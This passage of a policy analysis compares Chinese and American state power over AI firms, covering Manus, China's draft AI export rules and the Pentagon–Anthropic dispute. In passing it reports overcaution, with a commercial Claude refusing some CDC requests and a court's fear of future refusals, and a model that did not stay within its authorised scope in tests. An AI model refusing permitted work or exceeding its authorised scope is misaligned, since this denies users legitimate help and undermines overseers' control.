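Central agencies appear to control the travel restrictions, since they select people for their national importance. A restriction takes effect as soon as an official notifies the person. It can keep an engineer in Hangzhou but cannot make them work on what the state wants. An engineer turned back at the border could in principle go to court, but one who was only told to ask permission to travel would have little to challenge. The state also loses talent if the restrictions lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before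 officials consider them important.

### The Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Its developers started in China and moved the company to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy the company for about $2 billion. The sale should have gone through if moving abroad was enough to put a Chinese startup beyond Beijing's reach.

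In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase complied with the country's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, the deal was then reversed because of a security review under the NDRC, the economic planner. By May, Bloomberg was reporting that Beijing had demanded Meta unwind the purchase.

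The legal basis was the state's authority to review foreign investments, which it exercises under measures that took effect in January 2021. The process works like this:

1. A foreign buyer that would gain control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology, must notify a review office housed at the NDRC. The office can also open a review itself.
2. The office decides whether the investment could affect national security and, if so, examines it in more depth.
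3. If it prohibits an investment that the parties have already completed, they must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the earlier situation.

In applying this to Manus, Beijing treated a company based in Singapore as a Chinese business. The argument for doing so is that its technology and founders came from China. A foreign investor could reply that, by this reasoning, a startup can never stop being Chinese, no matter how much of its staff and operations it moves abroad.

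The authorities also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while investigating the purchase, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg repeats. No published order confirms the exit bans. If the report is right, the bans gave officials power over people central to the deal, regardless of where the company was registered.

We cannot tell which pressure mattered most to the parties. Chinese courts have little power over Meta, so it could have ignored the order, but roughly a tenth of its 2024 revenue came from advertisers in China. The founders may have worried about their freedom, and perhaps about relatives and colleagues in China. The security order may have been decisive only because of these other pressures.

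The outcome is nevertheless the strongest evidence in this section that fusion makes a state more coherent. The buyer and the sellers both wanted the sale, but the state opposed it and prevailed without a golden share or a party committee. That weakens the link between coherence and standing channels inside firms, since a country with arm's-length relations can also block or reverse foreign takeovers on security grounds. In China, though, the authorities reportedly also held the founders, and the law allows no court appeal against the decision.

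Central agencies can use this power to make a firm undo something it has already done. In this case, the order came less than five months after the deal was signed. It also hurts other Chinese startups, because foreign investors now have to consider that Beijing may cancel the sale that would have repaid them. Bloomberg also reports that Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms as part of the fallout.

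### The October 2026 export draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. The companies in the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), according to a later Reuters account carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A narrower proposal emerged three months later.

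On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. China has used the catalogue since 2001. In 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added algorithms to the catalogue, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include its recommendation technology in a sale. ByteDance said it would comply.

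The new draft has 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. A company can't export a prohibited technology at all, but it can export a restricted one if it gets a licence. Among the AI additions, six are prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The main AI entries, as summarised in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis, are these:

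| Subject | Export prohibited | Export needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data" |
| Cyber operations | Malicious-code generation that can attack critical, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in those same sensitive systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents above set thresholds |
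| Fake media | Some verification systems tied to the risks of moving China's data abroad | Detection systems with at least 98% accuracy and recall |
| Large models | None on size alone | Core technology of models that pass any of three tests |
| Hardware | None | Certain chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

In Chinese data law, "core data" bears on national security and the most vital parts of the economy. "Important data" is a wider category of information that could endanger security, the economy or social stability if it leaked. A model trained on important data can fall outside that entry if that data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer meets other conditions, or if the data is lawfully public.

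The entry on large models matters most to the leading laboratories. It covers a model's weights, key intermediate versions, source code and architecture, as well as methods for training it and running it efficiently. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three criteria.

The training compute threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it. ChinaTalk, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold.

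Four Chinese models met the size test of at least 2 trillion parameters as of October, by the same count: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they often build models that use only a small part of the network for each task. Such models can have many parameters without needing comparable training compute, so the size test covers models that the compute test would miss. In September Alibaba said it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

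One test is a global top-10 ranking at the time of export, which can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. The ministries did not say whose rankings count, and ranking bodies often disagree. This is the vaguest test and gives officials the most discretion.

Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat data and size as separate grounds in the entry, so a very large model would need a licence even if its developer trained it only on public text. Some foreign coverage makes the entry look narrower than it is. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the size test as applying to models trained on important data.

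### What stays outside the controls

The commerce ministry generally considers restricted technology exported when it moves from China to another country. Foreign customers who send questions to a model on a Chinese server receive answers but not the model itself. The ministry therefore excludes online access from its large-model controls, whether through an app, a website, hosted software or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software call the model. It also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

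Restricted technology can qualify for an automatic licence in several situations, including open-source release, a Chinese firm's own computing centre abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Xinhua quotes the ministry as saying that firms could in most cases export as soon as they reported. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would need no licence.

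As an example of how these rules apply together, suppose a private laboratory in Shanghai has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on only public data, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

1. The laboratory used no core data, so the ban on core-data models does not apply. The important-data entry does not apply either.
2. Its training compute is 30 percent of the threshold, so the model fails the compute test.
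3. It has 0.4 trillion parameters more than the size threshold, so its core technology is restricted. The laboratory does not need to check its ranking.
4. What happens next depends on how the model leaves China.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an API on Chinese servers | Outside the controls |
| The laboratory puts a small, compressed version on phones sold abroad | Outside the controls, if the final rules count it as lightweight |
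| The laboratory runs it on its own cloud in Frankfurt | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| A Singapore bank receives the weights and runs the model itself | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| The laboratory publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| An American company buys the laboratory | Export that needs a licence, on ChinaTalk's interpretation |

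After the laboratory publishes its weights, they are in the public domain and others can pass them on freely. Its private training code stays restricted, so it would still need a licence to sell that code to the Singapore bank. The laboratory might instead release a version with 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the size test. But if that version ranked ninth in the world for usage when the bank asked for it, it would still meet the top-10 test.

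Under the existing rules on technology trade, an exporter seeking an ordinary licence first applies to the commerce ministry, which has 30 working days to decide with the science ministry's advice. The exporter may hold substantive negotiations with the buyer only after receiving this preliminary approval. It then submits the signed contract, and the commerce ministry has another 15 working days to issue the licence. An American competitor could close the sale to the bank in the meantime.

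The rule in the last row of the table would put cases like Manus under export control as well as investment review. ChinaTalk argues that companies could then no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving abroad. This seems right for technology developed in China, because taking it to Singapore could be an export. It is less clear that the rule would cover technology a Chinese team built from scratch after leaving China.

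### Interim registration

The revised catalogue is still a proposal, but part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day it was published. Until the new catalogue is in force, the commerce ministry requires companies to register before they export any of the 40 technologies (商务部, 2026). The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Companies must also register exports that were already under way.

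Registration gives the ministry less power than licensing. The exporter tells the ministry the technology's recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. According to the ministry's answers to reporters, companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system, and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it settles the final rules.

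Two leading laboratories, DeepSeek and MiniMax, reportedly registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that they had completed registration and the procedures for open-source release and overseas use. Newspapers reported this as state approval, including The Business Times in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). That overstates what registration is, but the ministry may also have given some form of consent through the other procedures mentioned in the post.

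MiniMax confirmed that it had registered "some recently released and upcoming models" for open-source release and licensing abroad, according to *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, so the evidence for its registration comes from state media. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media account named no model versions, destination countries or documents.

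Neither company had a model on ChinaTalk's list of those above 2 trillion parameters. They may have expected to fall under the top-10 test, or registered larger models that they had not yet released. They may also have registered as a precaution, since doing so would be little burden and would please the ministry. If so, they were doing more than the rules required, but such an easy step is weak evidence of what they would do if the ministry refused a release.

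### How much the firms shaped the rules

The July talks concerned limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, but the October draft leaves online access alone and makes open release fairly easy. Those are the two main ways Chinese laboratories reach foreign users. The ministry acknowledges that it consulted major companies beforehand. According to the Taiwanese news report *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* (聯合新聞網), Yuyuan Tantian quoted two lawyers who had compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier and found that the new draft addressed several of the companies' concerns.

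The lawyers' comments would not be enough evidence by themselves, because state media have an interest in showing that officials listen. But the text of the draft is consistent with them and with the third view of fusion, in which Chinese firms bargain with the state over its rules. Officials may also have had their own reasons to leave online access unrestricted, since it keeps the weights in China and brings in foreign customers whose use the provider can monitor or cut off.

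The ministries say the controls are partly meant to keep tools for writing malicious code away from hostile groups and to keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says the catalogue also prevents foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" and that Beijing was targeting industries in which China has a growing edge.

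Export licensing also exists where state and firms are not fused. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in an American executive order of 2023 and in a January 2025 rule on exports of AI models, which Washington rescinded that May. China's commerce and science ministries can use licensing to stop or delay a transfer, but not to make a laboratory build anything. Drafting took months, but the registration duty applied at once. On paper, an exporter could challenge the refusal of a licence in court, but an AI firm that depends on the state for other permissions would probably hesitate to sue.

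The main drawback for the state would be lower adoption abroad. Many foreign developers choose Chinese models because they can download and run them on their own computers. If they expect delays or refusals, they may choose other models even before Beijing has refused anything. The draft also gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rules are final, since the controls would not cover anything already public.

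### After the comment period

The comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, still referred to the revisions as proposed. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a note dated 3 December from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also treats them as a proposal, though the firm's lawyers seem to have written it before the consultation ended. No final catalogue is known to have appeared by 3 December, and the ministry has not published the comments it received.

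The ministry took about six months to finalise a January 2025 draft on battery technology, and almost a year to finalise a draft from December 2022. If the new catalogue takes as long, it would take effect roughly between the spring and autumn of 2027. Laboratories will have to keep reporting their open releases until it does, because the registration duty has no other end date.

It may become harder to tell who decided to keep a model's weights in China. On 3 December DeepSeek published its own policy, which allows it to withhold the weights of future models it considers too risky, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). If DeepSeek later keeps a model closed, it could cite this policy whether or not the ministry had also objected.

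## What Washington can make its AI firms do

American officials can stop an AI firm from selling abroad, reverse a foreign investor's purchase of it, or buy from another firm instead. They have much less power to make a firm supply something against its will. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to do that to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence of how far the government's power over AI firms extends.

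### The levers in American law

| Lever | Who holds it | What officials can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Forbid a sale abroad, or require a licence for it | They cannot make a firm sell |
| Defense Production Act | The president, through the departments | Put defence orders ahead of a firm's other work | It is unclear whether the act can override a model's terms of use |
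| Procurement | Every agency that buys | Choose another supplier, or exclude one as a security risk | They may not use it to punish speech |
| Foreign-investment review | A committee of departments, and the president | Block or reverse an investment | The investor has to be foreign |
| Antitrust law | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and states | Seek to stop a merger or change how a firm does business | They usually have to persuade a judge |
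| Consumer law | FTC and states | Demand documents, and act against unfair or deceptive conduct | It does not cover lawful conduct that officials merely dislike |

Export controls work fastest. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue federal agencies. On paper, then, a Chinese exporter that is refused a licence has a clearer route to court than an American one.

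The president can also order a foreign buyer to give up an American company. Courts cannot review that decision, although in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a buyer had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. This power resembles the one Beijing used against Meta's purchase of Manus. American laboratories have taken money from funds in the Gulf states, so the power gives officials some influence over who finances them.

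Antitrust law is slow by comparison. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, but a judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025 and then refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Consumer cases can be quicker because firms often settle. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their photos.

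The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the only one of these laws meant to make a company supply something. It works roughly like this:

1. A department gives an order a priority rating because the country's defence needs it.
2. A company that normally sells the item has to accept the order and fill it before its other orders.
3. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime.

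Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms or if the supplier does not sell the item. An AI company could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that a model without them is a product it has never offered. The government could reply that deleting a sentence from a contract does not create a new product. No court is known to have ruled on these arguments.

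### The terms the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic was the first frontier-model developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, later in a version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and awarded it its $200 million agreement in July 2025.

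Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. Officers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what officers typed.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to the Pentagon's internal portal, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services.

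Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. The government replied that it already follows the law. CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use* reports that Trump officials said such mass surveillance is illegal anyway. The underlying disagreement was about who decides how the military can use AI. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to veto uses that Congress had allowed, and Anthropic did not want to sell a tool for uses it thought unsafe.

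Two episodes made the negotiations worse. In early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of the reply. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every contract draft it offered had allowed missile defence. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for exceptions.

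In January the military reportedly used Claude, through Palantir, in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Lin apparently describes the same episode but does not name the operation. Nobody disputed in court that Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

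### The refusal and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which limits or bars a supplier in government procurement on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. The first step would treat Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the second as essential to them.

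The Pentagon sent a final offer on Wednesday night. Anthropic said the new wording would let officials disregard the two safeguards at will. On Thursday, Amodei announced the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, and again offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In a social media post on Friday afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

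That ban on business with contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its contract did. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and they also own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. If the Pentagon had enforced Hegseth's words literally, Anthropic might have had trouble running its models for any customer.

Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting ties within days, some within hours. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as the ban. On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying it. Hegseth signed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

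### Two lawsuits under two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon's leaders | The head of any executive agency |
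| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

The judges disagreed from the start about how much harm Anthropic should have to bear while it waited for a ruling. On 26 March, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. In the opening of that order, the judges trace the designation to Anthropic's refusal. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the passage in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).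 According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supply during a war.

Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk rose as Anthropic grew "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's ideology. The government argued that it has more leeway over the speech of its own contractors. Lin replied that only a sovereign, not a customer, could ban other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

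She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk. She found that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on contractors' other business and had not shown that he considered milder measures. She also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. By then the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access a deployed model and disable it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

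The government won on some claims. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to drop a supplier. She also ruled for the health, commerce and veterans' departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA on a narrower claim, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

Supporters of the Pentagon object on practical grounds to Judge Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

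The D.C. Circuit came close to that position. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under Section 4713 without meaning any harm. Because Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but considered them irrelevant.

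This fear had some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and the agency fixed the problem. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and a model does not change once it is in place. Testing would probably reveal an unwanted refusal, though no test covers every request.

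Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious changes that Congress listed beside it. She warned that the majority's interpretation would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. A law firm article in The National Law Review adds that a software company that cuts off nonpaying customers could also be designated.

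The two courts can disagree about the statutes without contradicting each other, because Congress worded the statutes differently, but their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism must have provoked the sudden punishment, because the company's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. Katsas attributed the punishment to the contract dispute, since Anthropic had also campaigned on AI safety for years without trouble. But in February 2026 Anthropic both refused a new contract term and argued about it in public, so the earlier calm cannot show which of the two provoked the Pentagon. Lin had better evidence in the officials' own statements, although those statements also included complaints about the refusal.

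### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the petition is known. The government also appealed Lin's March order, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

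For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. Civilian agencies are not allowed to carry out Trump's ban, although they can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons. Defence contractors can use Claude in unrelated business, but the boundary is unclear because accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude may indirectly support a military contract. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the question.

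### What a firm can get from an American court

The government had to give Anthropic the record behind its decision, which contained very little besides Michael's memorandum. Lin could then compare what officials had told the public with what they had told Anthropic privately. A Chinese founder who receives an instruction by telephone has no such record to demand.

Anthropic also got quick protection from the most dangerous measure. Lin blocked the ban on contractors' other business with the company 27 days after Hegseth announced it. By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and at least one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A smaller company might have given in before any judge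 ruled, but Anthropic could withstand the wait. The D.C. Circuit noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

Other companies and their staff could support Anthropic publicly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and several technology trade associations also filed in support. Thayer filed a brief for the government. Some of the support was self-interested, as the trade associations told the court that their own members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. But no employees of Chinese AI firms are known to have openly opposed their defence ministry in court on a rival's behalf.

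Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and she did not order it to use Claude. The Pentagon also did not get Claude without the two limits, as it had wanted. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but excluded the company instead, perhaps because OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply models.

When Google left Project Maven in 2018, it lost only the sale, as a firm does in an arm's-length relation. Anthropic lost more because officials also targeted its business with other customers. The courts undid much of that extra punishment, but the D.C. Circuit has allowed Anthropic's exclusion from all defence contracts, which goes further than the loss of its own contract.

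The government's interest in Anthropic's products also gave the company some protection, and more to bargain with than a laboratory with a weaker product would have had. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, and offered government agencies access. Within weeks of the designation, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei, and news organisations reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model.

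### Requests, pledges and inquiries

Officials mostly pressure American laboratories through requests. The pre-release testing in the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, but a company that watched the Anthropic dispute may wonder how officials would react if it declined. Such caution would resemble the political awareness that Cheng and Lim describe in Chinese firms, although an American firm has a better chance in court if officials retaliate.

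On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. Its effect will depend on whether the companies publish enough for outsiders to notice when one breaks a promise.

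Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A president can create such a post, but he can give its holder authority over private companies only where a statute or the Constitution allows it. Clayton's influence on the laboratories will come mostly from his access to Trump and to the agencies that have legal powers.

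The FTC is one of those agencies. On 30 September, the day after the accord, an official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce its demands. Congress designed it to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so a company might reasonably see an inquiry as a sign of the White House's wishes. An inquiry does not mean that anyone has broken the law.

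Firms also hold back models on their own. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. Outsiders often find it difficult to distinguish such a decision from a delay that officials requested. A company may prefer to present either as its own choice, as DeepSeek now could in China.

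### Shares and national champions

In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Both arrangements would have seemed unusual in American policy a few years earlier. People have since discussed government stakes in AI laboratories, but no leading laboratory is publicly known to have given the government shares.

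The terms of any American proposal for a government stake in an AI company matter more than the stake's size. A small stake without votes would let taxpayers share in a laboratory's profits but give officials no say in its research. It might even weaken the state's control over the laboratory, because the government would lose money whenever its regulators fined the company or delayed a product. A stake with a board seat or a veto would be much closer to a Chinese golden share.

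The administration has also borrowed the idea of national champions. On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it planned to give this title to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The plan is meant to help American companies compete abroad with Chinese ones such as Huawei, partly by bundling chips, models and other products so that foreign customers can buy them more easily.

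Selected companies could get faster export licences, help with their foreign operations and federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. The Chinese champions receive comparable help, but they also owe the state work in their assigned fields. Nobody has reported such duties for the American companies. Washington could still use the programme to pressure them, since the Commerce Department would control both the benefits and the export licences, and a firm that depended on faster approvals would have more to lose from a dispute with the government.

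Anthropic's reported place on the list is odd because the Pentagon was still defending the company's exclusion in court that same week. One department would be promoting Claude to foreign buyers as a trusted American product while another told its contractors not to use it.

### Which of Beijing's levers Washington has

| Lever | China | United States at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State presence inside the firm | Party committees, and state directors in some firms | None known in the leading laboratories |
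| Permission to release a model | Filing with the CAC for public services | Voluntary testing only |
| Control of technology exports | Licences, with wider rules for AI in draft | Licences, mainly for chips |
| Reversal of a foreign takeover | Yes, as with Manus | Yes, through the president |
| Limits on staff travel | Reported for some private AI staff | No comparable system known |
| Exclusion of a supplier for its own terms of use | Firms would find it hard to contest | Yes, unless the D.C. Circuit reverses its ruling |
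| Compelled supply for defence | Emergency powers after a mobilisation decision | Defense Production Act, untested on a model's terms |
| Champion status | Since 2017 | Reported plan |

Washington's most important gain is the power to exclude a supplier under Section 4713. The law dates from 2018, but the D.C. Circuit's interpretation made it useful against an American company that openly enforces its own contract. Any agency head, not only the defence secretary, can use it, and most firms that sell to the government depend on more than one agency.

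Washington still has no general power to keep an AI model off the domestic market. Congress could create one by passing a licensing law, but a licensing office that followed published rules would still be an arm's-length regulator. A Chinese-style system would also require that the state could refuse a licence without giving reasons and that companies believed suing was pointless. After the California ruling, American companies have good reason to think suing is worthwhile, at least when officials have attacked them in public.

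## Does state control slow innovation?

China's party-state has more power over its AI firms than Washington has over American ones, and the second view of fusion predicts that Chinese firms invent less as a result. Economists have tested parts of this prediction using procurement contracts, investment records and software registers. State purchases seem to have helped some Chinese AI firms produce more software. State investment has a mixed record, and the best fund managers dislike it. No known study has measured how party committees, golden shares or fear of punishment affect the companies that train frontier models, so the evidence on these effects is indirect.

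### Police contracts and facial recognition

Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition software to search video from street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether working for the police also leads a firm to develop more software for private customers such as shops. A supplier may get to train its algorithms on police video and use them in all its products, but the engineers it assigns to the police have less time for other customers.

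The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms in the business and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese firms have to register new software with the industry ministry, MIIT, so the register gave a count of each firm's products. The main analysis covers the roughly 900 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, and combines three comparisons:

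1. It compares each firm's output before and after that first contract, so that lasting differences between firms, such as better founders, drop out.
2. It compares firms that had already won a contract with firms that would win one later. This removes trends that affected the whole industry.
3. It compares contracts from areas with many surveillance cameras per resident with contracts from areas with few. Both kinds bring money, reputation and official contacts, so the difference should mostly reflect the amount of video.

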